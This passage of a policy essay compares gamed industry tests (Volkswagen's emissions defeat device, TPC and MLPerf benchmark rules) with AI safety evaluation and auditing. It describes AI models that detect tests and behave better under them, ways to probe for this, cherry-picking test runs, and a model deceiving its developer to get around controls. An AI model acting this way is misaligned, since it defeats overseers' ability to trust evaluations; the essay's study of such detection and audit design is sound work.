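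Then it started to grow again, to 12 percent in 2023, though it seems to have levelled off in 2024. Meters inside the cars showed a higher figure, 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for 2023. The ICCT's Peter Mock had warned before the new test was introduced that its loopholes could allow this.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on petrol or a charged battery, did far worse. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, up from 3.7 times in 2021. The main reason is that the official calculation assumes people drive on the battery much more than they do, so a carmaker can benefit without doing anything unusual to the test car. Among new cars that produce emissions, the official average fell by 16 percent between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 1 percent.

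So incentives and test design matter as well as who writes the test, and perhaps more. Firms that help write a test can leave in loopholes they expect to use, which is a good reason to watch them. But a committee with no firms on it could also write a bad test, which firms could then exploit.

### Software that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the obvious precedent for evaluation awareness in AI models. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the cues the software used to detect a test, including the position of the steering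 wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

Repeating the official test could not reveal this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, in a study the ICCT commissioned. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

Other carmakers have argued that their cars are different, and in July 2026 they mostly won in England. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) summarises a judgment on claims by around 1.6 million people. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test. The judge held that a "defeat device", the legal name for a system like Volkswagen's, must sense the test, and that somebody must have intended it to make the emissions controls work differently during the test.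 Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers called this much narrower than the interpretation elsewhere in Europe and said they might appeal.

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, extends the term to AI models and drops the requirement of intention. A model has a defeat device if some cue separates tests from ordinary use, the model behaves differently in response without anyone declaring it, and its average score *φ* is better in tests by at least some margin Δ:

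$$E_{\text{test}}[\varphi] - E_{\text{use}}[\varphi] \ge \Delta > 0$$

Leaving out intention makes sense for AI, because training can produce such behaviour by accident. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simulation in which digital organisms evolved to reproduce quickly everywhere except in the test episodes, although nobody had designed them to do so. Under the High Court's definition, an AI model that learned to behave similarly would probably not contain a defeat device. The paper reports no known case in which deception originating with the AI itself had made a test fail and led to significant harm.

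### Where AI is harder to test

The comparison is inexact because some AI safety metrics come from outside industry. Academics wrote many of the benchmarks and led the drafting of the EU's code of practice. This is only partly reassuring, because authorship isn't the main cause of gaming. AI companies still choose which tests to report, and they run many of them on their own models.

A better objection is that AI companies have their own reasons to fix visible faults. Their customers soon notice if a chatbot insults them or an agent deletes their files, whereas drivers can't see nitrogen oxides, and other people breathe most of them. The companies' incentives are weaker for harms that are rare or fall on strangers, such as help with a biological weapon.

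For such harms, AI is in a worse position than cars because nobody can measure the true value. The EU has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021, and the latest dataset from the European Environment Agency covers 9.9 million cars and vans, so researchers now know both *r* and *l* in the formula for the gap. For an AI model they have only *l*, the test score. Safety also involves many quantities, and some of the harms people worry about have never happened.

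Rare failures make the problem worse. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent test requests show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester therefore needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

requests without a single failure. A perfect result on 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's official set, would rule out only rates above 1 in 4,000. On a service that handled 100 million similar requests a day, that could still mean 25,000 failures daily. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 3 million clean answers, and the judges would have to make almost no mistakes.

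AI models also change much faster than cars. The ICCT began studying the gap in Europe in 2012, and the new test came into use five years later, when many of the same car models were still on sale. AI companies replace their models within months, so by the time researchers have shown that a test gave the wrong result for one, its successor may have different faults.

### Where AI is easier to test

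A flawed AI model can also be quicker to fix than a flawed car. The EPA was still approving fixes for Volkswagen's cars in July 2018, almost three years after it accused the company. An AI company can change or withdraw a model on its own servers almost at once, although it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

AI tests are easier to repeat, too. A tester can send a model the same request in a hundred different wordings, but varying a car test that many times would be impractical. Testers can also keep the questions secret, at least at first, whereas a carmaker knows every second of the driving cycle in advance.

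The most useful advantage may be that outsiders can examine a model already in use. The West Virginia researchers had to put measuring equipment on cars and drive them, but anyone with an account can question a chatbot. Ferrara proposes varying one possible cue at a time, such as the format of the question or who seems to be asking, and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request laid out like an exam question but answers the same request in a casual message, it may be using the layout to detect a test, as Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel.

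Such probing has limits. A model might learn to recognise it, as Ferrara acknowledges. Some companies forbid outsiders to benchmark their systems, and outsiders can't question a model that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

### The metrics nobody writes about

Gamed metrics lead to lawsuits and articles, and metrics that work get less attention, so the published cases are surely biased toward gaming and can't show how often industry metrics fail. Suppose, for illustration, that firms have badly gamed 20 of an industry's 100 metrics. If people write about all 20 and only 5 of the others, four-fifths of the published histories will be about gaming. The fuel data are less biased because they cover nearly every large carmaker, including those with small gaps. For Toyota's cars without a plug, the gap averaged 9 percent from 2021 to 2023, compared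 with 26 percent for Renault's.

Successful gaming stays hidden, which also creates a bias in the other direction. Volkswagen sold cars with its software for about six years before the EPA accused it.

The octane number is a metric that worked. It measures how well petrol resists knocking, which happens when part of the fuel ignites too early and can damage the engine. American oil companies and carmakers developed the standard test engine together around 1930. In 1932, they compared its results with how fuels performed in cars on a hill in Pennsylvania. Some fuels did worse on the road than in the laboratory, so they changed the test.

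The carmakers had a strong interest in an accurate octane number, since customers would blame them for damaged engines. Drivers could also hear their engines knock. Most AI safety tests lack that kind of feedback. But the octane number didn't account for toxicity, and for decades refiners raised it by adding lead, which is poisonous.

### A flawed metric or none

Fuel ratings were a flawed metric with a mixed record. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2009 and 2020 the official emissions of new cars fell by 26 percent and real emissions by 12 percent. The real decline was about 1.2 percent a year, barely faster than the decline in official figures before the limits. But without the limits, cars might have become heavier and used more fuel, so the limits may have achieved more than this comparison suggests.

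Car buyers may have benefited from the gaming. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, it saved carmakers so much money that lower prices outweighed the harm to buyers from misleading ratings. But the extra emissions harmed people whether or not they had bought the cars. A gamed AI safety test could likewise harm people who never bought or used the product.

Tar ratings were probably worse than nothing, because some smokers switched to a light brand when they might have quit. PUE did good despite being gamed, because it led operators to look for waste. The difference lies mostly in how people responded to each metric. A flawed safety test is useful when a bad result makes a company find and fix a fault, but dangerous when a good result persuades someone to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. For example, a hospital might let a chatbot advise patients unsupervised because AILuminate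 had graded it Very Good, although that test doesn't check whether medical advice is true.

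## Which rules have made industry tests harder to game, and can AI use them?

The database industry's efforts to police its own test are unusually well documented. In the mid-1980s, database makers advertised speeds from a test called TP1, which simulated customers at cash machines. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, explains that TP1 left out the network and the time people take to press buttons, so a computer could process far more transactions per second than it would for a real bank. The test was also loosely defined, and nobody supervised the companies that ran it.

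In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a stricter test, DebitCredit. Vendors began to advertise DebitCredit results too, often after deleting key requirements to get a better figure. A better test did little good while nobody checked how companies ran it. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form a consortium, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). It added most of its controls after something had gone wrong:

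| Year | What had gone wrong | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Vendors dropped requirements and quoted only part of the price | Each result needs a public report on the test and a price for the whole system |
| 1990–91 | Rivals had no way to challenge a result | A board investigates challenges, and the members vote on them |
| 1991 | Advertisements claimed more than the results showed | Advertising must be accurate and complete, and the TPC can fine offenders |
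| 1993 | A consulting firm accused Oracle of building a feature for the test | No "benchmark specials" |
| 1993 | The TPC could remove a bad result only after publication | A TPC-certified auditor must approve each result first |

### Putting the price in the score

The TPC's first test, TPC-A, reported a speed together with a price for each unit of speed:

$$\text{price-performance} = \frac{\text{price of the whole system}}{\text{transactions per second}}$$

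The first TPC-A result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second, at a price of $25,500 per transaction per second. The highest ever was 3,692, at $4,873. Multiplying speed by unit price gives about $840,000 for the first system and $18 million for the fastest. The fastest system was 112 times as fast as the first but cost 21 times as much, so value for money had improved only about fivefold. Some of the speed increase also came from practice. According to Shanley, companies usually ran the first test for bragging rights without much tuning, and then learned from each other how to get better results.

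The members still argued about what the price should cover. Some sold only servers or database software and wanted a test without the terminals and the network. Opponents warned that this would make speeds look too high and prices too low, but the TPC published such a test, TPC-B, in August 1990. The first system tested cost $4,167 per transaction per second, about a sixth of the first TPC-A figure. Computers had improved in the meantime, but much of the drop probably came from leaving out the terminals and the network. In 2004 the TPC was still planning common rules for discounts and maintenance, which varied slightly from test to test (IT Jungle, 2004).

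Raising a chatbot's safety score can also make it refuse more harmless requests, which the score doesn't show. Printing the rate of needless refusals beside AILuminate's grade would be an easy way to apply the TPC's idea of reporting price alongside performance.

### Oracle's special option

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called "discrete transactions" to its database only to raise its TPC-A results. The firm said typical customers would not use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, and Shanley concedes that Oracle had a point, because the rules didn't mention features like this. They did require commercially available software, but a company could meet this requirement by including a feature in its product and switching it on only for the test.

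The TPC never ruled on Oracle's option, but in September 1993 it banned any technology or pricing "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" and that had no corresponding real-world use. The ban took effect in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule, and by October it had withdrawn all its results. This is good evidence that a rule against benchmark specials can work even if nobody proves a violation.

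The evidence that certified auditors made tests harder to game is weaker. Shanley says they stopped most non-compliant results before publication, which is plausible, but he worked for the TPC and doesn't say how many results they stopped.

### How useful software broke TPC-D

TPC-D, a later test, had 17 complicated questions of the kind a manager might ask about a company's data. They were supposed to represent questions that nobody could prepare for, but every vendor knew them in advance. Vendors then released software that could calculate totals while loading the data and look them up to answer a question. *TPC Benchmark Status* (Shanley, 1999) reports that the time needed for several of the questions fell almost to zero.

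A ban on specials couldn't solve this problem because the software was useful. A company that runs the same sales report every Monday doesn't want to wait while the computer adds up millions of sales again. The TPC's members agreed that customers benefited and that TPC-D had helped bring the software to market. As with SPEC's matrix300, a real improvement had spoiled the test. *The Making of TPC-DS*, a later account of TPC test design, says the TPC decided that TPC-D was "effectively broken".

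In the spring of 1999 the members voted by the required two-thirds majority to split the test into TPC-H and TPC-R. As Shanley reported that May, TPC-H bans precomputed answers and represents questions that aren't known in advance. TPC-R allowed precomputed answers and represented routine reports. The TPC retired TPC-R in January 2005, according to MDWiki's *Transaction Processing Performance Council*.

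More than 100 results from the first version of TPC-D stayed valid until August 1999. The TPC argued that the results were comparable because every vendor could have used the new software. This was fair to vendors but didn't help buyers much, since an older result and a recent one could measure quite different things.

### Did the controls drive vendors away?

Companies kept using TPC tests when the rules became stricter, even though the tests cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions. TPC-A was most popular in mid-1994, months after the TPC had voted for auditors and a ban on specials. By then 33 companies were publishing TPC results. By January 1998, TPC-C, a more realistic test, had 143 results, and TPC-D, which was more expensive to run, had 28.

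Interest in TPC results did fade later. In Software Memories (2009), a database analyst recalls advising companies in the 1990s that they would be at a severe disadvantage without good TPC results. By 2009 the analyst knew of little practically important product development that TPC-H had prompted. The expense may have contributed to this decline, but so may the age of the tests.

### MLPerf

MLPerf, the test of AI computers from which MLCommons grew, uses many of the same controls on current hardware. In its closed division, every company must run the same AI model, which allows direct comparisons. In its open division, a company may use another model or retrain it, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Having two divisions addresses the problem that broke TPC-D, because a company can show off a new idea without making everyone else's results incomparable.

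Companies can also use the open division to avoid a comparison. HPCwire's *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where's Everybody Else?* (2022) noted that Intel had moved from the closed division to the open one, while IBM was promoting its new processor's speed at running AI models without taking part in MLPerf. Even so, when 23 organisations submitted nearly 18,000 results in April 2025, most of the activity was in the strict closed division for data centres, AIwire (2025) reported.

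The companies check each other's work. Under the MLCommons submission rules as of 2024, each company that submits a result gets a seat on the review committee. Competitors can inspect the code and have about a week to file objections. If discussion doesn't settle an objection, the committee votes, and each company gets one vote, even on its own results. MLCommons calls this "balance of interests", as opposed to avoiding conflicts of interest. The committee can ignore faults that change performance by less than 2 percent, so that companies don't use technicalities to disqualify each other.

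Auditors also check some results. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes how an auditor reruns the test on the company's machine and checks that the result is within 2 percent of the original. The auditor may then ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. The answers should get worse while the speed stays about the same. If the answers stay good, the software may have stored them in advance. The company must also show that its software can speed up other models, or the same model with different settings. Weicker wanted a similar check for compilers in 1995 but thought the method still depended on skill and judgment.

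An MLPerf audit takes between four hours and several days. Companies can make checking easier by publishing instructions, as AMD does in *Posts tagged MLPerf* for its September 2026 results.

### Independent audits of AI companies

An MLPerf auditor only has to repeat someone else's speed measurement. A safety auditor can also check whether a company ran a test correctly, but this doesn't show whether the test was any good. For example, an honest auditor with a smoking machine would have confirmed most of the tar figures that cigarette companies advertised, even though the machine didn't measure how much tar smokers inhaled.

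An auditor can also try to check the test itself, for instance by changing its questions slightly and seeing whether the scores move when they shouldn't. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing the Audit* that such audits are fragile too, and describe five ways they fail.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, runs the main campaign for audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, announced it in January 2026, arguing that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026)). It raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. AVERI is a think tank that studies how to do audits, so other organisations would have to carry out most of them.

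Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors see training processes and internal records, interview staff, and examine the company as a whole. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system and matches the best current practice. At the second level, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors would have more access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

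An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It uses the same revenue and training-compute thresholds as California's SB 53. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, which includes following the safety framework the company wrote for itself, so a company with a weak framework could get an excellent audit report.

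Auditors may also go easy on their customers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and that payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

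Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Waiting periods would shrink the pool further, since many who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them. It might be sensible to start with strict disclosure and short waiting periods, then lengthen the waiting periods as more people enter the field.

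### Licensed verifiers and government testers

Someone also has to check the auditors, as the TPC did by certifying the auditors of its tests. In September 2026, California passed two laws on checking AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and will then bar unregistered auditors from audits that assess compliance with state law (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI. The agency must also decide how to suspend them for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor work.

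SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verifier (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), and the reward for hiring one is modest. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expected a separate Californian system to add to the confusion while national and international standards were still developing. The worry about cost is reasonable, though SB 813 tells the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already had done for similar rules.

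Other places have mostly not gone beyond studies and trials. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), the advocacy group behind the idea. Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft federal law that would go much further. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers to monitor the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. If a model broke the rules, the verifier would notify the US Attorney General and those of participating states, who could go to court.

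Government testers have an advantage over private auditors because they don't need a company to hire them again. President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describes the review as voluntary, so a company with something to hide could presumably stay out. The EU's AI Office can now evaluate models itself, without waiting for companies to volunteer. Government testing doesn't help buyers much, though, if the tester withholds the models' names, as the UK's institute did.

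### Publishing every run

Picking the best of many results, as companies could on Chatbot Arena, can also get a model past a pass mark. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing a safety test. If the company makes *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

With 20 attempts, this is 64 percent. An audit of the successful attempt would find nothing wrong with it.

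Neither the TPC nor MLPerf fully prevents companies from withholding bad results. The TPC's disclosure reports explain how a company got a published result, but a company that dislikes a result needn't publish it. MLPerf lets companies withdraw some or all of their results before publication. Withholding results does little harm in a speed test, where luck matters less and buyers mostly want to know the machine's best performance, but it does more harm in a safety test, where the failures matter most.

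An AI version would need a log whose entries the company can't edit. The company would enter each test before running it, then add the result and the model version. An auditor with access to the company's computing records could look for tests missing from the log. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing rules give little guidance on how to report AI evaluations rigorously, and it proposes a standard format that would make the reports easier to compare. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders currently can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad findings.

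Details of tests on weapons or cyberattacks could help criminals, so companies have a good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but this rarely justifies hiding how many tests a model failed. The Illinois law lets companies redact audit reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and requires only that they describe and justify the redactions. The bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* guarantees even the attorney general only a redacted copy. Without the full report, a regulator can't judge whether the redactions were necessary.

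### Secret questions and expiry dates

TPC-D failed partly because its questions were public and fixed. Looking back, Shanley wrote that software can eventually optimise any set of questions known in advance, however complex. TPC-H dealt with this by banning one technique. Keeping the questions secret would have stopped the next technique as well, but vendors would have had to trust whoever kept them. MLPerf partly does this by withholding some of the random numbers that generate the test's workload until about a week before the deadline.

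Secret questions leak when testers use them, so the best evidence comes from new ones. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 10 percent of AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts, and MLCommons then tries 1,000 reserve prompts of the same difficulty. The margin of error for the difference between the two rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{12{,}000} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.019$$

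If the rate on the new prompts were 13 percent, luck would be an unlikely explanation, so a thousand prompts are enough to detect fairly small amounts of tailoring. It is harder to ensure that the new prompts are equally difficult, which requires assigning prompts to the two sets at random before anyone uses either.

An expiry date guards against results that become misleading without anybody cheating. SPEC retires old suites, and the TPC eventually removed the old TPC-D results. Those expiry dates were months or years away, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company changes the model or the software around it. They want audit findings to list the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when a condition fails. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review.

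The annual audits in Illinois are too slow to establish whether a particular model is safe. They are better suited to matters that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. MLPerf is a more encouraging example for the tests themselves. Its 2024 rules set a target of two rounds a year for each main benchmark, and planning for a new test begins about 28 weeks before companies submit results. AI safety benchmarks could probably keep to a similar timetable if someone paid for the new questions.

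### Who should write the tests?

Both the TPC and MLPerf let the companies they test write the rules, and both have produced useful tests. This works because one company's inflated score hurts the others. The TPC's members agreed to ban specials after one member was accused of using one, and to replace TPC-D even though some had excellent scores on it. But rivals have no reason to complain about a weakness that helps them all, such as the ventilation holes in cigarette filters.

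AI companies could easily be in that position. They compete over whose model is safer, but they may all prefer a test that makes AI in general look safe. The committee behind an AI safety test therefore needs voting members who don't sell AI, especially when it decides what to measure and where to set the pass mark. Companies could still give technical advice and check each other's results. MLPerf takes a step towards this by sending proposals for new benchmarks to an advisory board and seeking opinions from people who don't submit results.

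California's law follows the mixed approach. The working groups that advise the state must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish the standards itself, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the final version, verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply to the state. This lets them update their tests quickly, but if several verifiers qualify, a company can choose the one whose tests its model will pass. The agency could prevent this by requiring all verifiers to use a few common tests.

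### Penalties

The TPC could order a company to withdraw a misleading advertisement, and it fined companies for major violations. Shanley thought this had stopped the most blatant misuse, but admitted that journalists and customers still wanted the TPC to do more. Even so, in September 2009 the TPC publicly reprimanded Oracle for breaking its advertising rules. MLCommons has similar rules for MLPerf. Companies must say when a result is unverified, and may not compare an MLPerf result with one from another test (MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*).

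Penalties for bad scores can encourage gaming, as the EU's fines on carmakers did. Fines for misreporting make gaming more expensive without punishing honest companies that score badly. AI laws should therefore punish a false or missing report much more harshly than a poor result.

The Illinois law mostly does this. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit, hiding a serious incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $3 million fine is at most about 0.6 percent of a company's yearly revenue, and it is trivial for the largest. A public finding that a company lied about safety may matter more than the fine.

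### Checking tests against real incidents

None of these controls would reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. To find that out, someone has to compare the test's results with what happens outside the laboratory, as engineers did for octane numbers and researchers did for cars.

Suppose tests suggest that an AI agent wrongly deletes a customer's files once in every 100,000 tasks. That predicts 10 deletions in a million tasks, but the company's records show 50. The tests have understated the danger by a factor of five, and their designers can look at the 50 cases to find out what they missed. The comparison requires a count of harmless tasks as well as accidents, and usually only the company has both.

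Incident reporting rules are a start. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and members of the public can report them too. In Latham & Watkins's summary of the definition, most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. All of these events should be far too rare to show whether a test works, so companies would also need to report less serious failures and near misses.

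The results will also be hard to use. From 2029, the state will publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined figures, so nobody outside the government will be able to match an incident to a model and its test scores. The anonymity protects companies that report honestly, and without some protection they might report less. The state agency could match incidents to test scores itself and publish only how well each test had predicted the incidents. This would embarrass the people who wrote bad tests without naming any company.
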